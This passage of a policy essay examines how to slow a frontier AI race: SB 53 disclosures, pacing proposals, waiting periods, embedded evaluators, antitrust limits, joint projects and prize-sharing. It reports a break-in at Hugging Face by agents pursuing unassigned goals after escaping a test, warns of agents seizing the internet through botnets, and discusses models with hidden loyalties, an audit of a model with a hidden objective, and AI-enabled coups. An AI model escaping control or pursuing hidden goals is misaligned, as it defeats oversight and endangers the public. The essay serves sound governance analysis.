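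SB 53 can influence a developer's decision to slow down in one indirect way, by holding the developer to its own promise to pause. This may achieve little. Anthropic's revised policy now commits it to delay only if it has a significant lead, so continuing in a close race would be consistent with its framework. The law lets a company revise its framework in this way as long as it publishes and justifies the changes.

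Disclosure could also help by showing developers that their rivals are being careful. In the two-developer example, this can be enough to keep both cautious if neither would gain by rushing alone. The existing rules are poorly suited to this purpose, because the quarterly reports on internal use are confidential and SB 53 does not require an outsider to verify published reports. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in such reports, but accepts that outsiders can hardly confirm them without access to the models and surrounding systems.

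Audits would make reports more believable. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) noted that it often remains unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, had by then committed to outside checks. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in their trial review of OpenAI suggest that such checks are worthwhile. But even a good audit doesn't change the reward for being first. In Gan's model, that reward is why developers race harder as safety requirements make the work less dangerous.

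OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after SB 53 and the European powers had come into force. Legal risk may have contributed, but OpenAI would also have had good commercial reasons not to release a model that exceeded its permitted limits so soon after the Hugging Face break-in.

### Compliance costs and box-ticking

Nobody seems to have measured what these laws cost frontier developers. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, written for company lawyers, lists the work SB 53 creates, including setting up an anonymous reporting channel, identifying protected employees, defining when the company has "discovered" an incident, and filing quarterly reports. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* expects each additional report to be fairly cheap for a company that already documents its tests, but does not analyse costs.

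On a generous estimate of 100 compliance staff at $500,000 each, a developer would spend $50 million a year, which is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its latest rate. The burden would be much heavier for a small company, which is a good reason for California's $500 million threshold. The European duties on documentation and training data have no such threshold, and some of the 30 or more companies that received requests are probably far smaller than the leaders.

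Staff time may also be a better measure of the reporting burden than money. If the researchers who know a model best have to spend a week on a report, they can't spend that week testing the model. This would be a loss if the report only repeated what the company had already published. Regulators have limited staff too, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* warns that pursuing missing disclosures can divert them from dealing with worse conduct.

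The evidence for box-ticking is stronger than the evidence for high costs. Companies earned credit under the White House commitments by joining a consortium, and the frameworks they published after Seoul often left the important decisions open. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague agreement. But published commitments and frameworks have some value even when they change nothing at first. Zhu could count the weakened commitments, and the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI, only because developers had published what they would do.

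More precise duties would make superficial compliance harder. SB 53 requires a developer to justify a revised framework, and the European code calls for a list of changes that explains how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a developer can satisfy either duty with a general statement, for example that safeguard requirements have become "less prescriptive". He proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens it. This would take little effort, since a marked-up copy of the old text would provide much of the list. Anthropic has published such copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in February 2026.

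## Agreements to slow down together, and antitrust law

None of the American rules described so far makes a developer slow down, and a developer that slows down alone risks its place in the market. In 2026, employees and chief executives of the leading companies called for the companies to slow down together. But if the companies set a shared limit themselves, they would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which may be illegal under antitrust law, the law that protects competition between companies.

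### The argument for pacing

In the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. They cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company would slow down by itself. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape the wording.

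Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a fuller case on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he thought had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, which had shown what a group of agents could do when pursuing goals nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

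He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so researchers could not study those dangers in them. Researchers can do so now, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. Developers would keep training models, but more slowly.

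Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that Amodei does not explain how he arrived at 6 to 12 months. A second Il Foglio article, *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), asks why anyone needs a worldwide agreement on speed to stop agents from escaping a badly configured test environment, when companies could isolate their tests better, report incidents quickly and pay for the damage they cause.

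This is a good answer to the Hugging Face break-in, which happened in a test for which OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards. It is a weaker answer to recursive self-improvement. If each new model arrives sooner than the last, engineers have less time to find out which barriers the new one can get through. The case for pacing therefore depends mainly on how much AI is speeding up AI research, and the public evidence for that comes largely from the companies. Anthropic reports, for example, that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into its systems, but that figure does not measure how much faster the research goes.

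Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, especially China.

### What the companies promised

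Anthropic committed immediately to embedded evaluators, whether or not its rivals followed. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day that frontier development needed to be paced and wrote of the evaluators that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Neither company promised at that point to develop its next model more slowly.

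Other executives promised less. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to slow a race, because a company could still use the withheld model to build the next one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a variation of Amodei's plan (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported a slowdown, but WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* notes that the executives had no common plan.

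President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Accord that Trump and six companies signed later that month provided for outside evaluators but did not limit the speed of development.

Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier development more generally. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the government could block the training or internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release.

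Amodei announced at the same time that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called this "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's delay was thus unilateral, and there is little sign yet that the companies are slowing down together.

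### What a shared limit would restrict

A shared limit must apply to something that inspectors can measure. The law firm Holland & Knight lists three candidates from Amodei's proposal: the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Gan's common rule limited the share of computing power that goes to capability research, and Musk's remark suggests a limit on release. Each limit leaves developers some way to cheat:

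| What the rule limits | What inspectors would check | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for a training run | Number of chips and hours of use | Divide the run into parts, or use undeclared chips |
| Computing power for capability research | How teams divide their chips between types of work | Label capability research as safety research |
| Release to customers | Which models customers can use | Use the strongest model internally |
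| AI's part in AI research | Which models work on research code | Use an unfinished version of the new model |

Limits on release are the easiest to check but do the least to slow development. Limits on training runs are also fairly easy to check because the largest runs occupy huge data centres. However, developers would find ways to get better models from the same number of chips, so a fixed limit would slow progress but not determine its speed. Capability research is closest to what developers should limit according to Gan's model, but it is the hardest to measure because one experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

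A rule could instead depend on what a model can do. Holland & Knight gives the example of a model that can exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate. Its developer would have to pass specified safety checks before developing it further. Such a rule would not restrict harmless models, but would also give developers a reason not to look very hard for dangerous abilities.

Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period before new AI models can be used for AI research. Freedom Bunker reports that when a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. This would give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor.

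Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team needs 120 days to build its next model with the help of an older model, or 60 days with the help of its newest one. If it had to wait 14 days before using the newest model, it would complete about 12% of the work with the older one during the wait. It would then finish the rest with the newest model in 53 days, for a total of 67. Now suppose AI has improved, and the same work takes 60 days with the older model and only 10 with the newest.

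| Waiting period | Time to the next model now | Time to the next model after AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 10 days |
| 14 days | 67 days | 22 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| 90 days | 105 days | 60 days |

With a 60-day wait, development becomes only one and a half times as fast, instead of six times, because the older model finishes the work before the newest one may start. The rule therefore has the most effect when AI speeds up research the most, which is the case that worries Amodei. Anthropic's 14-day wait would add only a week in the first case and 12 days in the second.

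### Who would check

Amodei wants evaluators inside a company partly because an outsider can't tell which models are working on its research code. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he offered them desks, badges, company computers, and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control, except that the company could remove sensitive information. It could not remove findings for being unfavourable. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside banks.

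Evaluators with this access could compare a company's records of chip use with what it had promised, and ask staff about any differences. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, voluntary pacing can collapse if cheating stays hidden for too long, so these checks could help sustain it.

Evaluators seem to have less access than was promised. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who can't see the code for the next training run can't confirm that a company is keeping its newest model out of that work.

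The evaluators' independence is also in question. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine objects that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. This tie is less direct than a fee, but it would still be awkward if METR had to decide whether Anthropic had broken a limit that its rivals were obeying.

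Evaluators can check whether a developer follows a rule, but someone else has to write it. Hassabis has proposed a standards body, which could set the same tests for every developer so that none could choose the easiest. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, has proposed that the government cap the risk developers may create. This cap would in principle be better targeted than a limit on chips, because a developer that made its models safer could move faster. But inspectors would have to turn test results into a probability of catastrophe, which nobody can do reliably. To enforce a limit on chips or a waiting period, they would only have to count chips or days. Both a standards body and a risk cap would depend on someone with access to the developers' systems, so embedded evaluators could support either.

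### How antitrust law applies

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. The Supreme Court has interpreted this to ban only unreasonable restraints. A court considering a pacing plan would therefore have to decide whether the companies made an agreement and, if so, whether it restrained trade unreasonably.

A company that decides on its own to slow down has made no agreement, so Anthropic's six-week delay is lawful on this point even if it makes Claude worse than it could have been. It can be hard, however, to tell a company's own decision from an agreement. OpenAI's charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that the promise to stop competing might count as OpenAI's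 own decision, but that assisting the other project needs its consent and could turn the arrangement into an agreement.

If there is an agreement, courts apply one of two tests. Some kinds of agreement are illegal per se, so a court condemns them without asking what effect they had or why the companies made them. Price fixing is the usual example, and agreements made only to restrict output are another. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms to it.

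A pact to limit training could count as restricting output, because customers would get fewer or later improvements. Holland & Knight thinks even a strong safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court puts in this category. The firm advises that companies that jointly pay for safety research but set their own timetables are in a much better position than companies that agree to slow down.

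Even under the rule of reason, the companies may not be able to argue that slower competition is safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers would have to show that their agreement helped competition, for example by giving customers the confidence to buy powerful models.

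The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of the usual three times that amount. Anthropic and OpenAI could use it for joint research on how to detect a deceptive model. But Felstead points out that the Act expressly excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not cover a joint pause.

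Legal uncertainty can discourage cooperation that courts would allow. In a joint exercise in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have kept them from including unreleased models. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, because a developer could fix faults before the model reached customers.

### The lawsuit against four developers

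Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September (TechSpot, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*, 2026), six days after Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that this will make the subscriptions less valuable.

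The main evidence is the public statements of 12 September, when the leaders of the other three companies responded to Amodei with approval. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* adds that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to the July letter. The employees who signed that letter did not bind their employers, but OpenAI helped with the wording, which may help the plaintiffs' case.

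The plaintiffs accept that AI development should slow down for safety, but they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

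The subscribers must allege facts that point to an actual agreement, as the Supreme Court has required since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), and four executives can praise the same idea without agreeing to do anything. The subscribers must also show that they lost something. Google has released four new models since mid-October, so it is hard to argue that its customers were already getting slower improvements. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, as Freedom Bunker reports, but the subscribers would have to show that it did so under an agreement with its rivals.

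No ruling in the case appears to have become public by early December. The suit may discourage cooperation even if it fails, because an executive who has just defended against one antitrust claim will hesitate to join a phone call about training limits.

### Waivers and government mandates

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", CBS News reported. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Altman was right about embedded evaluators, because each company can admit them without consulting the others. But a joint limit on training requires companies to coordinate, and even Amodei's waiver might let them discuss a limit without letting them adopt it.

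Felstead had proposed several remedies in March. Congress could amend the research Act to allow restrictions on output that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, through an open process with a time limit. It could also copy a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust rules when they share information about cyber threats. Without new legislation, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could restore their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. Companies could also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

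The last two remedies would be quicker but offer less protection. Officials can promise not to prosecute, but subscribers could still sue. Informal approval from the White House would not protect a pacing agreement. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about their scheme to support prices, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity.

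The Trump administration rejected the idea of an exemption, according to Tom's Hardware, and it is unclear whether any agency has granted one since. Some on the left also oppose an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for one a ruse.

A government mandate would avoid most of these problems. Companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another, so the Sherman Act does not apply to their compliance. Competitors may also lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition, under a rule the Supreme Court developed in the 1960s. A mandate would also bind developers that would never have joined a voluntary pact. Amodei called regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective method of pacing. He wanted companies to set voluntary standards in parallel only because laws take time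 to pass, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

### Whether a slowdown protects the leading companies

Critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because they are ahead. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI tools, told NPR that in a freeze "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate". He estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, said that smaller companies shut out of the market would have to sell themselves to a larger one or close. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that "a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" would favour the few companies with the most chips, money and customers.

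Whether the critics are right depends on which developers the limit applies to. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of a follower, and both would otherwise advance at the same speed. If the limit stops everyone, the follower can't catch up while it lasts. If it halves everyone's speed, the follower will need 12 months instead of six to reach the leader's present level. But if it halves only the leader's speed, the follower gains half a month's progress every month and catches up after a year. A limit that applies only at the frontier would thus reduce the leader's advantage.

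Anthropic proposed thresholds of this kind in June for other duties, including audits and safety reports. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, those duties would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Using the same thresholds for a speed limit would exempt most start-ups, but it could also miss a small developer with a dangerous model. Anthropic suggests replacing the computing threshold over time with one based on capability.

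Exempting the followers creates a safety risk. In the example, the two developers are level after a year. If the limit ended then, they would be in the kind of close race that is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A frontier limit would therefore have to cover each follower as it caught up, and end only when safety research had made enough progress.

A fixed end date would reassure small companies that they won't be shut out forever, and would limit what incumbents could gain from a freeze. But even a short freeze could help the leader, because customers who choose its model during the freeze are slow to switch afterwards. The freeze might also end before the models were safe. Amodei's proposed waiting period is a compromise. It would have a set length for each new model, but an agency could extend it, so much would depend on the agency.

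Public control would answer Frosst's objection to private coordination, but companies can influence public rules too. Il Foglio compares Amodei's plan to a familiar strategy in which a company accepts a burden and then gets the state to impose it on its rivals. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, complains that Amodei offers plenty of ideas for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could shut it down.

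Both sides can find some evidence in Anthropic's conduct. A draft federal bill that it shared with Congress leaked in the autumn, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill not clearly better than no bill because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei took a stricter position in his November essay, writing that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that a company that complies with AI legislation should still be liable for harm its carelessness causes. A company that only wanted protection from competitors and courts would have little reason to ask for either.

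## Fewer developers, joint projects and shared rewards

A limit on the speed of AI development leaves the reward for winning the race in place, so inspectors must keep checking that developers comply. Other proposals would reduce the number of developers or make first place worth less compared with second.

### Mergers

When two developers merge, they can no longer take customers from each other by rushing. The merged company also bears all the losses from an accident that would have hurt both.

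In most of the formal models, having fewer rivals is safer, but the effect of a merger depends on who merges. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity *e*. If *e* is 0.5 and the leader is 0.4 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.8, so the disaster risk is 20%. If the second and third teams merge and become 0.2 more capable, they halve the lead, and the risk rises to 60%. If the leader absorbs the third team instead and gains the same 0.2, its lead is large enough that it chooses complete safety.

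Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come later without the intense rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. A merger of the two would include the strongest developers but leave Google close behind, and it looks unlikely. Press reports in November 2023 said that OpenAI's board had approached Anthropic about merging and that Amodei had declined. Antitrust authorities could also block the deal.

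### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI, and to assist it instead. This could have a similar effect without a merger. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be the project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

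This promise would mainly change the leader's incentives. A leader that expects help from its closest rival can spend months on testing without fear of losing its place. But the leader has to believe the promise, and OpenAI decides whether the leader shares its values and how likely the leader is to succeed. OpenAI's investors would lose a great deal if it decided the conditions were met. In a close race, each developer can also believe it will be first, so the promise may never take effect. Anthropic and OpenAI are in roughly that position now.

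OpenAI may no longer intend to keep the promise. Altman, its chief executive, left it out of the new principles he published in April, *Our principles* (2026). He wrote only that OpenAI would sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that the company would no longer step aside. However, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June, with the promise unchanged. No other leading developer appears to have made a similar promise.

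### A single national project

A government could put the leading companies' chips and staff into one project. According to Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), Western companies would then no longer race one another, although teams inside the project still might. The benefit would be smaller if laws could have restrained the separate companies anyway. Some safety benefits of competition would also be lost, since competing developers look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

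A joint American project could either lengthen or shorten the American lead in a race with China. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading American company would reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months and its Chinese rival in 30. By pooling American chips, a joint project might get there in 20 months. The lead would grow from six months to ten, and the project could use all ten for safety work before going further. But if China responded by pooling its own chips and got there in 23 months, the lead would shrink to three months.

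A national project therefore makes this race safer only if it speeds up domestic development more than it provokes rivals abroad to speed up, and if its leaders then use the lead to slow down. Forethought points out that a government might find it politically hard to pause a project it had created to beat China.

### An international laboratory

An international laboratory could also end the race between countries, if every country capable of racing joined. Supporters often cite CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. Its members pay for it together and share the results, so none of them loses when another country's scientists make a discovery.

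Particle physics is an easy case because no member could make much money or win a war with the discoveries. A country that had AGI to itself might do both, so each member would have a reason to run a secret project alongside the shared one. In the role-playing games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues described, at least one team usually cheated on agreements to slow AI development or pursue it jointly. The members would therefore need to inspect one another's large data centres, because otherwise the joint laboratory could become one more competitor in the race.

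A joint AI project would also be harder to fund than CERN. CERN costs its members a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, which is about what Anthropic now takes in every week.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* is more detailed than most proposals and includes a draft treaty in plain English. It is part of *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most of which Forethought describes as work in progress that it does not plan to take further.

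### Public development that puts safety first

Governments could also add a careful competitor to the race, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found can help in some circumstances. The earlier AGI example, in which every firm loses 20 in a catastrophe, shows one reason. A firm expected −2 if it won and −8 if it stood aside for a rival with a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. If its only rival is instead a public project with a 5% chance of causing one, the firm expects −0.05 × 20 = −1 from standing aside, so it does better to let the public project win.

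For this to work, the public project must be much safer than the firm and have a good chance of finishing before any other private developer. Otherwise the firm still fears losing to a reckless developer.

The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, an article about this research, says that Switzerland is "advancing a similar model". It does not name the project, presumably Apertus, a language model built by two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The public money came through the body that oversees the federal universities, and the telecommunications company Swisscom (2025) also contributed. The developers publish the training data and code with the model, so anyone can inspect how they made it.

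However, Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", said Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, when the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 in July. In *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), an engineer at a Swiss company that uses the model estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. SATW's *Compliant by design* reports that Apertus was trained for several months on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, and the model already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources. The developers plan to release version 2.0 in 2027.

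A project that far behind gives Anthropic or OpenAI no reason to slow down, because neither expects to lose to it. Apertus is good evidence that a public body can build a useful, open model on a modest budget. To test the economists' idea, a government would have to spend enough to compete at the frontier without rushing development.

### A smaller prize for winning

Developers could also keep their separate projects and share the gains. In the original two-developer example, the market was worth 10, a developer that rushed alone took 8 of it, and each rushed release cost both developers 2. Suppose each now hands a fifth of its sales to the other. If both have sales of 5, the payments cancel out. If A rushes alone, it pays B 1.6 and receives 0.4, which leaves it with 6.8, or 4.8 after the expected cost of an accident. B ends up with 1.2 instead of nothing. The payoffs are now:

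| | B is cautious | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 5, 5 | 1.2, 4.8 |
| A rushes | 4.8, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

Caution is now better by 0.2 whatever the rival does, so neither developer has to trust the other. Any share above one sixth has this effect.

A team that receives part of its rival's prize minds losing less, which lowers its enmity, *e*. Sharing works less well with more rivals, because the losers must divide what the winner gives up. Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives the disaster risks below for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, with *µ* = 1 and full enmity before sharing.

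| Part of the prize the winner gives up | Disaster risk with two teams | Disaster risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% |
| A fifth | 33% | 79% |
| A third | 0% | 77% |
| Half | 0% | 73% |

In a race between five teams, the winner would have to give up about three quarters of the prize before all of them took full precautions. Sharing the prize and having fewer developers therefore support each other.

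Sharing the rewards can also reduce the incentive to race towards a catastrophe that would hurt everyone. The results of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* apply to races with a large prize "for the winner alone". In the AGI example, the winner's expected payoff was 6 higher than that of a firm that stood aside, because the winner had a 60% chance of receiving a prize of 10. If the winner had to give half the prize to the other firm, each would expect 3 from success, and neither would gain by being the winner.

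None of this addresses harm to outsiders. For example, if rushing made the whole market bigger, partners who shared their sales might both rush and split the extra profit.

### Ways to share the prize

The best-known proposal is the Windfall Clause, which researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2020. A developer would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profit for the general good. In one illustration, a company gives away nothing from annual profit below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profit between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. With world output at about $120 trillion, payments would start at an annual profit of $120 billion. A company with an annual profit of $2.4 trillion would give away about $250 billion, or a tenth of its profit.

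Giving money to the public has a weaker effect on the race than giving it to the rival. Suppose each developer in the original table donates half of any sales above 5. A lone rusher then gets 4.5, so mutual caution becomes stable. But if one developer rushes, the other still gets 1 by rushing and nothing by being cautious, so mutual rushing is stable too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that firms would often gain by signing such a clause, especially when the race is more dangerous. Even so, a clause that starts at $120 billion in profit would do little to discourage a hurried release today.

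Cross-ownership could send the money to the rival instead. If each developer in the example owned a fifth of the other, their owners would face the payoffs in the table above. Court documents showed in early 2025 that Google held about 14% of Anthropic. Anthropic held no comparable stake in Google, so only Google's incentives changed. In the example, a one-sided stake would have to be above 20% to make its owner cautious, and the other developer would still rush. Companies that own parts of one another also have less reason to compete on price, so the added safety could come with higher prices for customers.

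Guaranteed access would share the technology by requiring the winner to license its model to the runner-up on fair terms. A developer that lost time on safety tests could then still serve its customers. Desmarais quotes Altman's view that AGI has a "ring of power" and that the answer is to share it widely. But the runner-up would need to trust governments as well as the winner. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that Schlag justified the Swiss model by saying that access to foreign AI was not guaranteed, and gives the example of the American export controls that blocked Claude in June. Access also has to wait until the model is safe, or a second company could cause the same disaster.

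All these arrangements depend on the winner paying after it has won. OpenAI once capped what its shareholders could earn. It explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that without a cap it might "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". The cap was high, since the first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. In 2025, before the cap had cost investors anything, OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company and gave them ordinary shares without a cap. It also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, as Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. A contract that gave rivals a right to sue for their share would be harder to abandon.

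Nobody seems to have tested prize-sharing on people. Researchers could do so with only a small change to Fernández Domingos and Han's game, such as awarding 67 points to the winner and 33 to the loser instead of 100 and nothing.

### The danger of concentrated power

A single project might have fewer accidents and still be more dangerous, because its leaders could use it to seize power. Seizing control of a country normally takes the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse or warn others. Forethought argued in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that AI that could do their work would remove this protection. The head of a project or a government could build systems that obeyed only one person. Someone could also secretly train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everybody, or a small group could keep the strongest models for itself.

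Forethought explains why a single project would make a coup easier. No rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose a hidden loyalty in the project's models. The project would not have to sell its best model to keep up with competitors, so its leaders could have capabilities nobody else had. It would probably also work more closely with the government than several companies would, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Even without a coup, customers would have worse access to AI and no other supplier.

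Merging developers would also remove some of the people best able to check their work. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026). A single project would have no equally capable rival to test its models. If its managers wrongly decided that a model was safe, no other developer would be using a different method that might reveal the mistake.

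A single project is also a single point of failure for security. It would have fewer systems to defend and better government protection, but it would be a more valuable target because a successful thief would get the best model in the country.

For some dangers, however, each additional project adds risk. If each of five projects has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that nobody can stop, the chance that at least one will is about 23%. A single project would be safer even if its own risk were 15%. Several projects are better when one can expose or resist another's misconduct, such as an attempted coup. The choice therefore depends partly on whether a person seizing power or an AI escaping control is the greater danger. Forethought thinks centralising would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this is very uncertain.

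Leaders of large companies have also warned about concentrated power. Altman wrote that a decentralised future is much better than one in which a few companies control superintelligence. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that he proposes wide access to AI but does not mention competition between many providers. His proposal would leave OpenAI in a central position. A company can also withdraw access to its model, so wide access gives only limited protection against the company itself.

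### Divided control, audits and licences

Designers of a joint project could divide control over it, for example by requiring several governments, or the legislature as well as the president, to approve each large training run and any military use. Forethought suggests barring the project from political lobbying and investment in media companies, and letting many firms adapt and sell its models. But it doubts that such limits would be strong enough, because a project that became very powerful might ignore them. The limits would need somebody able to enforce them, whereas rival developers restrain one another because each wants to survive. Nobody has tried to divide control over an AI project of this importance.

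Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties. In a small test of this idea in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which was the only team without access to the model's weights and training data, failed. This suggests that an audit can work if the auditors get deep access. But Anthropic wanted the teams to have a fair chance, while project leaders planning a coup would try to obstruct the auditors.

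A third option is to keep several developers and license them all under one rule. They could still check one another, and the government could require strong security from each, or provide it. American nuclear power offers some support for this approach, because safety improved at the reactors that moved into competitive markets while one regulator still oversaw the whole industry.

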